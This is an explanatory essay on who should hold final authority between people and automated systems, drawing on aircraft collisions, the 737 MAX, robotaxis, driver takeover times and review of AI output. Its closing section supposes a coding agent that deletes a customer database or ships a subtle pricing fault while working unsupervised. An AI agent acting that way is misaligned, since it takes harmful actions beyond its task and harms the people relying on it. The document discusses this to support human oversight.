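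A safe stop is a third option. In the first example, stopping is better than letting either party prevail if it results in a loss of 1, but the person should prevail if the loss is 2.

### When the person is too late

The calculation assumes that a person who has authority will use it in time. Inagaki, one of the two engineers who questioned the maxim that people must have final authority, argued that the answer changes when the person will not act in time. He studied engine failures during take-off. Above a certain speed, the crew can no longer stop on the runway, and just below it a pilot has almost no time to choose between stopping and continuing. Inagaki concluded that neither the pilot nor the automation should have authority at every speed.

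With the same invented costs, who should prevail depends on how often the person decides in time. Suppose a decision that comes too late costs 8. If the person is in time in 90 percent of disagreements, letting the person prevail costs 0.9 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 8 on average, or about 2.1, which is still less than the machine's 3. If the person is in time in only half of them, the cost rises to 4.7 and the machine should prevail. The two options are equal when the person is in time in about 76 percent of disagreements.

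This is the best argument for giving a machine authority only in stated emergencies, as carmakers do with automatic braking.

### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers disagree about whether the pilot or the automation should prevail near the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, an A320 will bank no further than 67 degrees when the pilot holds the stick fully to one side, and will reach at most 2.5 g, or two and a half times the normal load, when the pilot pulls it all the way back. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777. Beyond a bank of 35 degrees the control wheel resists, but the pilot can bank further by using more force.

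With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the aircraft is to stalling. A soft limit helps when exceeding the limit is less dangerous than staying within it. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 rolled over above the Pacific and fell about 30,000 feet. The recovery put about 5 g on the aircraft and damaged its tail, but everyone on board survived. A hard limit on load might have prevented that recovery, although a hard limit on bank would probably have prevented the roll.

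Hard limits also depend on accurate sensor data. In 2008, a computer on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight controls responded by pushing the nose down twice, injuring at least 110 passengers, according to Australian investigators. Airbus aircraft compare several sensors and drop some of the hard limits when the readings disagree. This makes the automation less likely to override the pilots wrongly, but it also removes the protection of those limits while the crew is dealing with a failure.

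It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is better, because the two makers' fleets differ in age, routes and crews. Hard limits seem reasonable where pilots almost never need to exceed them and the sensors are very reliable. The case for soft limits is stronger where designers are less sure of either condition.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, which detects a threatening aircraft and coordinates with its TCAS to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructs what happened when TCAS and the air traffic controller gave opposite orders.

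The controller in Zurich was working alone while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a fallback mode without its visual collision alert. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the order to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

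Either order would probably have worked if both crews had treated it the same way. The table shows the likely result of each combination.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing ignores TCAS and stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Collision | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | The aircraft move apart | The Tupolev passes above |

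The crews were following different rules. The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions and a visual lookout as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against a TCAS order. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, required TCAS to coordinate the aircraft but left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". This freedom makes sense for one aircraft on its own, but it is dangerous when TCAS orders work only if both crews follow them.

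Nobody had a good chance to correct the mistake. The controller learned that the Boeing was descending only 13 seconds before the collision, because TCAS did not send its orders to the ground. TCAS could reverse its orders only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, but these two were descending together. The Tupolev's copilot mentioned the climb order again eight seconds before the collision, but nobody acted on it. Joe and colleagues cite research on nuclear control rooms that found that successful crews question improper procedures. The copilot did so here, but a higher-ranking crew member's decision stood.

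The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but pointed out that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS. At night, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots, neither crew could judge the danger by eye until the last few seconds. Because p was low and the crew had little time, the machine should have prevailed under the decision rule.

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives TCAS orders precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. ICAO now agrees, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website.

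A clear rule does not guarantee that crews will follow it. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes how a Germanwings Airbus and a small business jet came dangerously close in 2011. They were 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally, according to a summary of the findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum. One crew obeyed TCAS at first, but then followed the controller instead.

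Sometimes the parties disagree because they are looking at different things. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final report CFG444/AZA 9117* describes a controller who told a crew that he did not understand the TCAS instruction to climb when the conflicting traffic was above them. The pilot replied that there was apparently traffic below. There is rarely time to settle such a question in the air, so crews and controllers need to know beforehand who prevails.

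### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing traditionally gave pilots final authority, but on the 737 MAX it added software, called MCAS, that could repeatedly override them. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s at a steep angle to the oncoming air. It relied on one sensor at a time, and when that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

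On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigators reported that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots could reverse each movement with a switch on the control wheel, but five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could start again. They eventually lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

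The pilots formally had final authority, since two cockpit switches would have cut power to the tail motor. A crew flying the same aircraft the previous evening had used them and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the pilots of flight 610 also faced false warnings about speed and altitude. The investigators found that Boeing had wrongly assumed a crew would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

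The second accident showed that knowing about the switches was not enough to save the aircraft. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches after MCAS had pushed the nose down. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail by hand with the backup wheel. The flight data indicate that they restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

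MCAS also treated each disagreement as if it were the first, although a pilot who keeps reversing a machine gives evidence that the machine is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that p, the probability that the machine is wrong, is 0.1 when the pilot first reverses the software. Suppose also that a pilot who is right reverses it again 90 percent of the time, and a mistaken pilot does so 50 percent of the time. Each further reversal then multiplies the odds that the machine is wrong by 1.8, and after four of them p is about 0.54. The exact figures don't matter much, but a machine should stop long before a pilot has reversed it 20 times.

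Boeing's redesign follows this reasoning. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the tail further than the pilot can counteract with the control column. The first change makes the software less likely to be wrong, and the other two limit the harm it can do when it is wrong.

### A robotaxi that may reject advice

Robotaxis reverse the usual arrangement, because the machine decides whether to accept a person's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is based on questions to seven American companies. Every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a remote assistant. Waymo wrote that its driving system can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate".

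On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

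Markey's office argued that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance, and it does. There is reason to expect the same problem elsewhere, because a car requests advice when it cannot resolve a situation itself, so it often lacks the evidence needed to reject a wrong answer.

The car can still weigh how bad each mistake would be. Suppose it estimates a 60 percent probability that the school bus is active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability falls to about 7 percent. If passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, and a needless wait counts as 1, the expected harm is about 7.3 for driving on and 0.9 for waiting. The car should therefore wait, even though the assistant is probably right. A second "No" from an assistant who judged independently would reduce the probability to about 0.4 percent, and the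 car could then go.

A designer could therefore let one party keep the car stopped but require stronger evidence to release it. Cars would then block traffic more often. In this example, the exchange with the second assistant takes perhaps half a minute, which seems a reasonable delay near children.

The assistant's answer was only part of the problem. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, that some of its cars had stopped for school buses and then set off again before the signals ended. Waymo had updated the software in all affected cars by 17 November 2025. But NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after that date, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry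 covers 2,895 cars.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This suggests progress, although a lack of citations does not prove that the cars always stopped. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause of the January incident. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* estimates that the final report will take 12 to 24 months.

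A different problem arises when a car correctly follows a person's directions and the situation then changes. Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) doesn't explain exactly how the collision happened. Still, permission to proceed should probably lapse when the car can no longer detect the person who gave it.

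People outside the car may also want the authority to take it off the road. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were running, but the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The district had no power to compel Waymo, but California's regulator had that power in its own state and used it in November 2026, barring the company's cars from freeways after several had entered construction zones.

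### Responsibility without authority

David Woods, a researcher who studies how people work with complex systems, warned in the 1980s about machines that recommend a solution and leave a person to accept or reject it. The person remains responsible for the outcome and can formally override the machine, but has no effective authority without a way to tell when the machine is wrong.

Elish, who later studied the nurses at Duke, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers by leaving the nearest operator to take the blame.

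Woods's point fits the 737 MAX well. The Lion Air pilots were responsible for the flight and had a way to disable MCAS, but nobody had told them MCAS existed. It also fits the Zurich controller, who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart but could not see what TCAS had ordered. It fits the Tupolev's commander less well. He heard both orders and could have climbed, so he had effective authority, though the rules he worked under were poor guidance.

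The school-bus case reverses Woods's point. Waymo's system formally had the final decision, but the assistant's one-word answer let the car proceed, so the assistant had more effective authority than the company's description suggests. Waymo should therefore treat these answers as driving decisions, with suitable training and checks, rather than as suggestions.

Blame has fallen both on the people closest to an accident and on the organisations behind them. After Überlingen, a bereaved father blamed the controller and killed him. But BFU also criticised the company's management for tolerating a single controller at night, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four company employees, including managers. After the Lion Air crash, much of the early discussion concerned the pilots' skills. Later inquiries concentrated on Boeing's design and on how regulators had approved it, and in 2021 Boeing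 agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

The trade press article *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (School Bus Fleet, 2026) blamed the remote assistant two days after the investigators' preliminary report, which named no probable cause. Yet the regulator's recall inquiry concerns the software, and no official has blamed the assistant alone.

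Elish's argument therefore describes early reactions better than final findings, at least in these cases. But these cases were famous and had long investigations. A minor incident, such as a warehouse robot dropping a parcel, doesn't get a long investigation, so the first explanation may well stand even if it is wrong. A company can reduce this risk by recording what the machine displayed, what the person could have done and how long the person had to do it.

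### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. Besides these powers, the Act requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly answers Woods.

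These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the change. Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which the EU regulates under separate laws.

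The US defence department's Directive 3000.09 sets its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Some weapons that defend bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks are exempt from the senior review required for other autonomous weapons. Their operators must still be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

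## Handing a task back to a person in time

The authority to take over is of little use to someone who cannot do so in time. To take over, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, choose a response and carry it out. These steps partly overlap.

Suppose an automated car on a motorway approaches a broken-down lorry that it cannot steer around, while the driver is reading a message on a phone. The times below are invented.

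| Step | What the driver does | Time | What would slow it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the warning and looks up | 0.8 s | A warning light without a sound |
| Understand | Sees the lorry and realises that the car will not avoid it | 1.0 s | Heavy traffic that hides the lorry |
| Choose | Checks the mirror and decides to brake | 0.7 s | A free lane that makes steering an option |
| Act | Drops the phone and presses the brake | 0.5 s | A laptop on the driver's knees |

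The time margin is the time available minus the time needed, and it is one part of the operating margin. If a driver needs three seconds to take over and the car gives seven seconds' warning, the time margin is four seconds.

### Why the average driver is a poor guide

If a car travelling at 30 metres a second warns its driver 210 metres before an obstacle, the driver has 7 seconds to respond. Suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. The share who respond too late depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution is symmetrical, while a log-normal one is skewed to the right, so most drivers are a little faster than average and a few are much slower.

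| Warning distance | Time available | Too late if times are normal | Too late if times are log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 5 s | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 210 m | 7 s | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 300 m | 10 s | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

The two distributions nearly agree at five seconds, so a small experiment with a short warning could not distinguish between them. At seven seconds, the log-normal distribution predicts that more than five times as many drivers will take over too late as the other distribution does.

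Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that real takeover times usually have the longer right tail. A designer therefore has to plan for the slow drivers. In the log-normal example, the average driver still needs only three seconds, but limiting late takeovers to one driver in 1,000 requires about 11.6 seconds of warning, or nearly 350 metres.

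Even this is optimistic, because it counts drivers as in time if they touch the brake before they reach the lorry. A car that slows by 6 metres a second every second needs 75 metres to stop from this speed, so the driver must start braking within 135 metres, or 4.5 seconds, of the warning. About 14 percent of drivers would start too late to stop, though some could still steer around the lorry or hit it at low speed.

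### What takeover experiments found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. Each study measured the time from a warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 mean times, which averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

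Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment to find out what lengthened these times. The last two rows are each based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time available instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | −1.00 s |
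| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | +1.19 s |
| A warning sound instead of only a visual warning | −1.41 s |

A longer takeover time in the first row is not necessarily worse, because drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry. A very fast response may be a sign of panic. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and take over early.

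Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to set a safe warning time. They analysed mean takeover times, but crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and the means excluded drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a crash hurts nobody, and in most of them the same people took part in several conditions, so they may have learned to expect a takeover. However, the means and standard deviations rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, which suggests that whatever slows the average driver also lengthens the tail of slow responses.

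Liang and colleagues list 11 experiments that recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended time was at least as long as the longest one tested, so these figures are closer to lower limits than to best values. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They also warn that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. This is plausible, but they describe the effect only in general terms and cannot say how early a request would have to be for this to happen.

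Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it.

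Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres a second, it is eight seconds, and it drops to seven a second later if neither vehicle changes speed. It keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, so the 78.5 percent is partly a result of how the measure is calculated and does not show that people drove worse than the automation would have. Many drivers presumably took over because they could already see the gap closing. The figure does show that the danger often peaks after the takeover. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the conflicts had still not ended after five seconds.

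Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which people drove worse for the first 20 seconds after an automation failure than manual drivers did after a gust of wind. A test that measures only the time until the driver's first movement therefore misses some of the risk.

### Hands on the wheel

A car can easily check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but having them there mainly shortens the last of the four steps. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it also helps with the others. Seventy-six people supervised a car on a Swedish test track for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about three seconds ahead. The test car did not brake or warn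 the driver.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of three experiments with 106 drivers. In one Part of the series, 21 of 76 participants hit an object in the car's lane although they were looking at it. Thirty of the 76 had to keep their hands on the wheel and 46 did not, but the two groups responded in much the same way. The experimenters had told everyone that the car might not react to objects in its lane, yet almost all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected it to act. They had noticed the object without understanding that they had to avoid it themselves.

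Only people who reported high trust in the automation crashed. They gave these ratings after the event, so the crash may have influenced them. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest benefit from holding the wheel. But hands on the wheel are clearly not enough to show that a driver is ready, and neither are eyes on the road, even before vigilance begins to fade.

### Matching the response to the speed of the failure

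When a failure happens too fast for a person to understand it, someone has to work out the response in advance. In 1983, Bainbridge proposed a rule for choosing the response based on how fast the failure develops. The examples in the table are new.

| How fast the failure develops | Response | Example at a chemical reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Automatic | A relief valve opens when the pressure jumps |
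| Too fast to diagnose, but slow enough for a few actions | A practised drill that buys time | The cooling pump stops, and the operator opens a backup line from memory |
| Over several minutes | The operator finds the cause and then acts | The cooling pipe slowly narrows |

Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for any process that can fail within seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the company should not build the process. If a drill needs more actions than one person can manage in the time available, the machine should do some of them. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it without waiting for anyone.

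The rule assumes that people know when the failure began. But a controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, as with the scale in the cooling pipe. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If the controller hides a cooling failure for the first seven minutes, the reactor operator's six-minute margin becomes a one-minute shortfall.

Bainbridge also explained why diagnosis takes minutes. Operators who ran a process by hand came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge.

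By this rule, seven seconds is enough time to carry out a drill but not to diagnose a problem, and few drivers have practised a takeover drill. This is a good reason to have the car brake by itself if the driver does not respond. In the earlier example, the car could wait 4.5 seconds for the driver and still stop before the lorry.

### When nobody takes over

A minimal risk condition is a stable state, such as a safe stop, that an automated car brings itself to when it cannot continue. If the car has a driver, this state is a fallback in case the driver does not respond. A robotaxi without a driver has to reach it without human help.

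A minimal risk condition need not be safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. Stopping on a level crossing or beside a fire may be worse than continuing with a faulty sensor. A better design ranks several options, such as the next exit, then the hard shoulder, then the lane itself, and keeps enough sensing and braking in reserve to reach at least one of them.

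Leaving the lane can also be the wrong choice. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise explained in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Choosing a minimal risk condition therefore requires some understanding of the situation, which an automated system often lacks when it can no longer continue driving.

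Some machines cannot safely stop mid-task. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a heart-lung machine has to keep pumping during an operation. For these machines, the minimal risk condition is a simple form of continued operation, such as level flight at constant thrust. Someone must be able to take over from there, so safety depends partly on that person's skill.

### Whether skills fade

De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment on the loss of unused skills, in which Ammons and colleagues taught 300 people to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead. Half practised for one hour and half for eight, and they returned after a break of between one day and two years. After a year or more, people did worse than at the end of their training but recovered within about 15 minutes. Although that is short for a refresher course, it is far too long for someone who has to take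 over in seven seconds.

Some skills fade faster than others. Fleishman and Parker found in 1962 that people remember continuous tracking tasks well, and a later review concluded that people forget procedures made up of separate steps more easily. If so, a pilot who rarely flies by hand might still hold the aircraft steady but forget what to do next.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' ability to control the plane by hand and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots,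 so it cannot show that their skills had declined.

The evidence on pilots generally has this weakness. De Winter and colleagues also discuss a simulator study in which short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less practice to begin with. A proper test would require one group of pilots to stop flying by hand for a long period, and few airlines would agree to that.

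*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, compared four Polish centres before and after they began using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

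The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods. The centres also carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier. The result also does not show that the doctors had lost a skill in the usual sense. After three months, they may have got used to waiting for the computer to flag something, a habit they might lose as quickly as they acquired it. A study that followed the same doctors through a period without AI could help show whether they had lost a skill or formed a habit.

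### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight controls stopped enforcing the hard limit that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls.

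The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed what followed in its final report of 2012. The copilot who was flying took the controls within about a second of the autopilot disconnecting, but the crew did not understand what had happened. The aircraft was flying normally and needed very little input from them, but the copilot pulled the nose up and climbed to about 38,000 feet. The aircraft was stalling within a minute of the disconnection. A continuous stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

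The usual measure of takeover time would have looked excellent, because the copilot acted almost immediately. The crew failed at the second step, understanding. They could also have used the middle part of Bainbridge's rule, because Airbus had a drill for unreliable airspeed that told pilots to set a known nose angle and thrust. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, so the drill would have given them enough time.

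The automation made the situation harder to understand. At very low measured speeds, the stall warning stopped because the system treated the data as invalid. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

The BEA found that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Although many people cite the accident as an example of lost flying skills, it is therefore better evidence of a gap in training. It also suggests that more manual flying on ordinary approaches would not have been enough.

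### Practice, simulators and earlier warnings

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In 2017 the American aviation regulator similarly asked airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit. Regular manual work takes little time and keeps people familiar with the real system. But pilots usually fly manually in good weather and on routine flights, so they rarely practise the emergencies in which they would have to take over. Performance may also drop while the person is in control, which matters if the automation does the job much better.

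People can practise handling emergencies in simulators. Bainbridge thought that a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that learning to respond quickly and accurately required a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Crews also know that something will go wrong in a simulator session, so an instructor who wants to test the first two steps should leave some sessions uneventful and vary when the failure comes.

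Earlier warnings help without any training, but only if the machine can detect the problem sooner. They may also bring more false alarms, because distant objects are harder to identify. The figures below are for the same log-normal example, with the standard deviation kept at half the average.

| Design | Average time needed | Warning | Drivers too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 3 s | 7 s | 2.1% |
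| Earlier warning | 3 s | 10 s | 0.3% |
| Earlier warning, but false alarms make drivers slower | 4 s | 10 s | 1.5% |
| Practice that makes drivers faster | 2 s | 7 s | 0.2% |

Warning drivers three seconds earlier prevents most of the late takeovers, but false alarms that delay drivers by one second undo most of the benefit. Practice that makes drivers a second faster prevents about as many late takeovers as the earlier warning. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were roughly a second faster in their second takeover than in their first, although they may have been faster because they expected another one, and nobody knows whether the gain would last for months.

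The choice of remedy should depend on which step fails. A louder or earlier warning helps a driver who has not noticed the problem, but it would have done little for the crew of Air France 447, who heard the warning and did not understand it. They needed practice with that failure and clearer instruments. Regular practice is hard to arrange for a driver who may have to take over only once a year, so the designer should rely more on the car braking automatically and stopping in a well-chosen place. If the car can do neither, continuous shared control at least keeps the driver steering.

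## Checking and approving what the machine produces

Someone who checks a machine's finished work can take an afternoon, rather than the seconds a driver has to take over from an automated car, but must reconstruct what the machine did and why. Suppose a web shop asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code by itself, to speed up its checkout page. The agent changes 60 lines so that the page stores each price for an hour instead of looking it up every time. Every line works, but the shop cuts its prices at noon on sale days, so some customers will pay the old price until one o'clock. A reviewer can find this fault only by knowing how the shop sets its prices, which the 60 lines don't show.

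While writing code, an agent may also install software and read or delete files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore distinguishes checking the code from checking the actions the agent takes to produce it. It is fine to review the code afterwards if nobody is using it yet, but that review doesn't help if the agent has already deleted the customer database.

### Four ways of checking

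A company can review every item, a random sample, or only the riskiest items, or it can approve each of the machine's steps before it runs.

Suppose programmers produce 100 changes a day, of which 5 are faulty. Five reviewers check 20 changes each, at 15 minutes a change, which takes 5 hours. They catch 80 percent of the faults, so 1 gets through. Then the company adopts coding agents and output doubles to 200 changes, of which 10 are faulty. Each reviewer now has 40 changes, which would take 10 hours at the same pace. If the reviewers still spend only 5 hours and catch only half of the faults because they are hurrying, 5 get through, which is five times as many as before.

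The table compares what the company could do with the 200 changes. It assumes that the riskiest half contains 8 of the 10 faults.

| What the reviewers check | Total time | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Every change, carefully | 50 hours | 2 |
| Every change, in a hurry | 25 hours | 5 |
| A random half, carefully | 25 hours | 6 |
| The riskiest half, carefully | 25 hours | 3.6 |

Reviewing by risk is the best use of the 25 hours only because the company can tell which changes are risky. If the riskiest half contained fewer than 6.25 of the 10 faults, a hurried review of all the changes would catch more of them.

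Of the two half-reviews, only random sampling lets reviewers estimate the total number of faults, even though it looks worst. Reviewers who find 4 faults in a random half, and who know they catch 80 percent, can estimate that the half contained 5 and the whole day's work 10. A company that reviews the riskiest half should therefore also check a random few of the changes it rated low-risk, to find out whether they are.

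Approving each step can stop a harmful action but reveals little about the finished code. If each change takes 30 actions and a person spends five seconds on each approval request, 200 changes produce 6,000 requests that take more than eight hours to answer, and the person would probably still miss the shop's pricing fault.

### Automation bias

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what the machine has already suggested as well as on time, the only factor in these figures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, and it can affect even a reviewer who has looked at that evidence.

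A trial in Pakistan in 2025 tested whether training protects people from automation bias. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with error-free advice, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reports.

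The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect help that the first group missed rather than harm from the errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to separating these effects, because the experts in its experiment estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 percent before they saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched sides to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. The rate of these harmful switches must be higher among assessments in which the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not make them more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

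Other experiments have found much bigger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, so the radiologists had some reason to believe the later ones.

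*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from participants having no reason to check. The Pakistani physicians were experts, but they too may have had less reason to check because their patients were fictional.

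The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. Designers can respond by making a suggestion as easy to reject as to accept.

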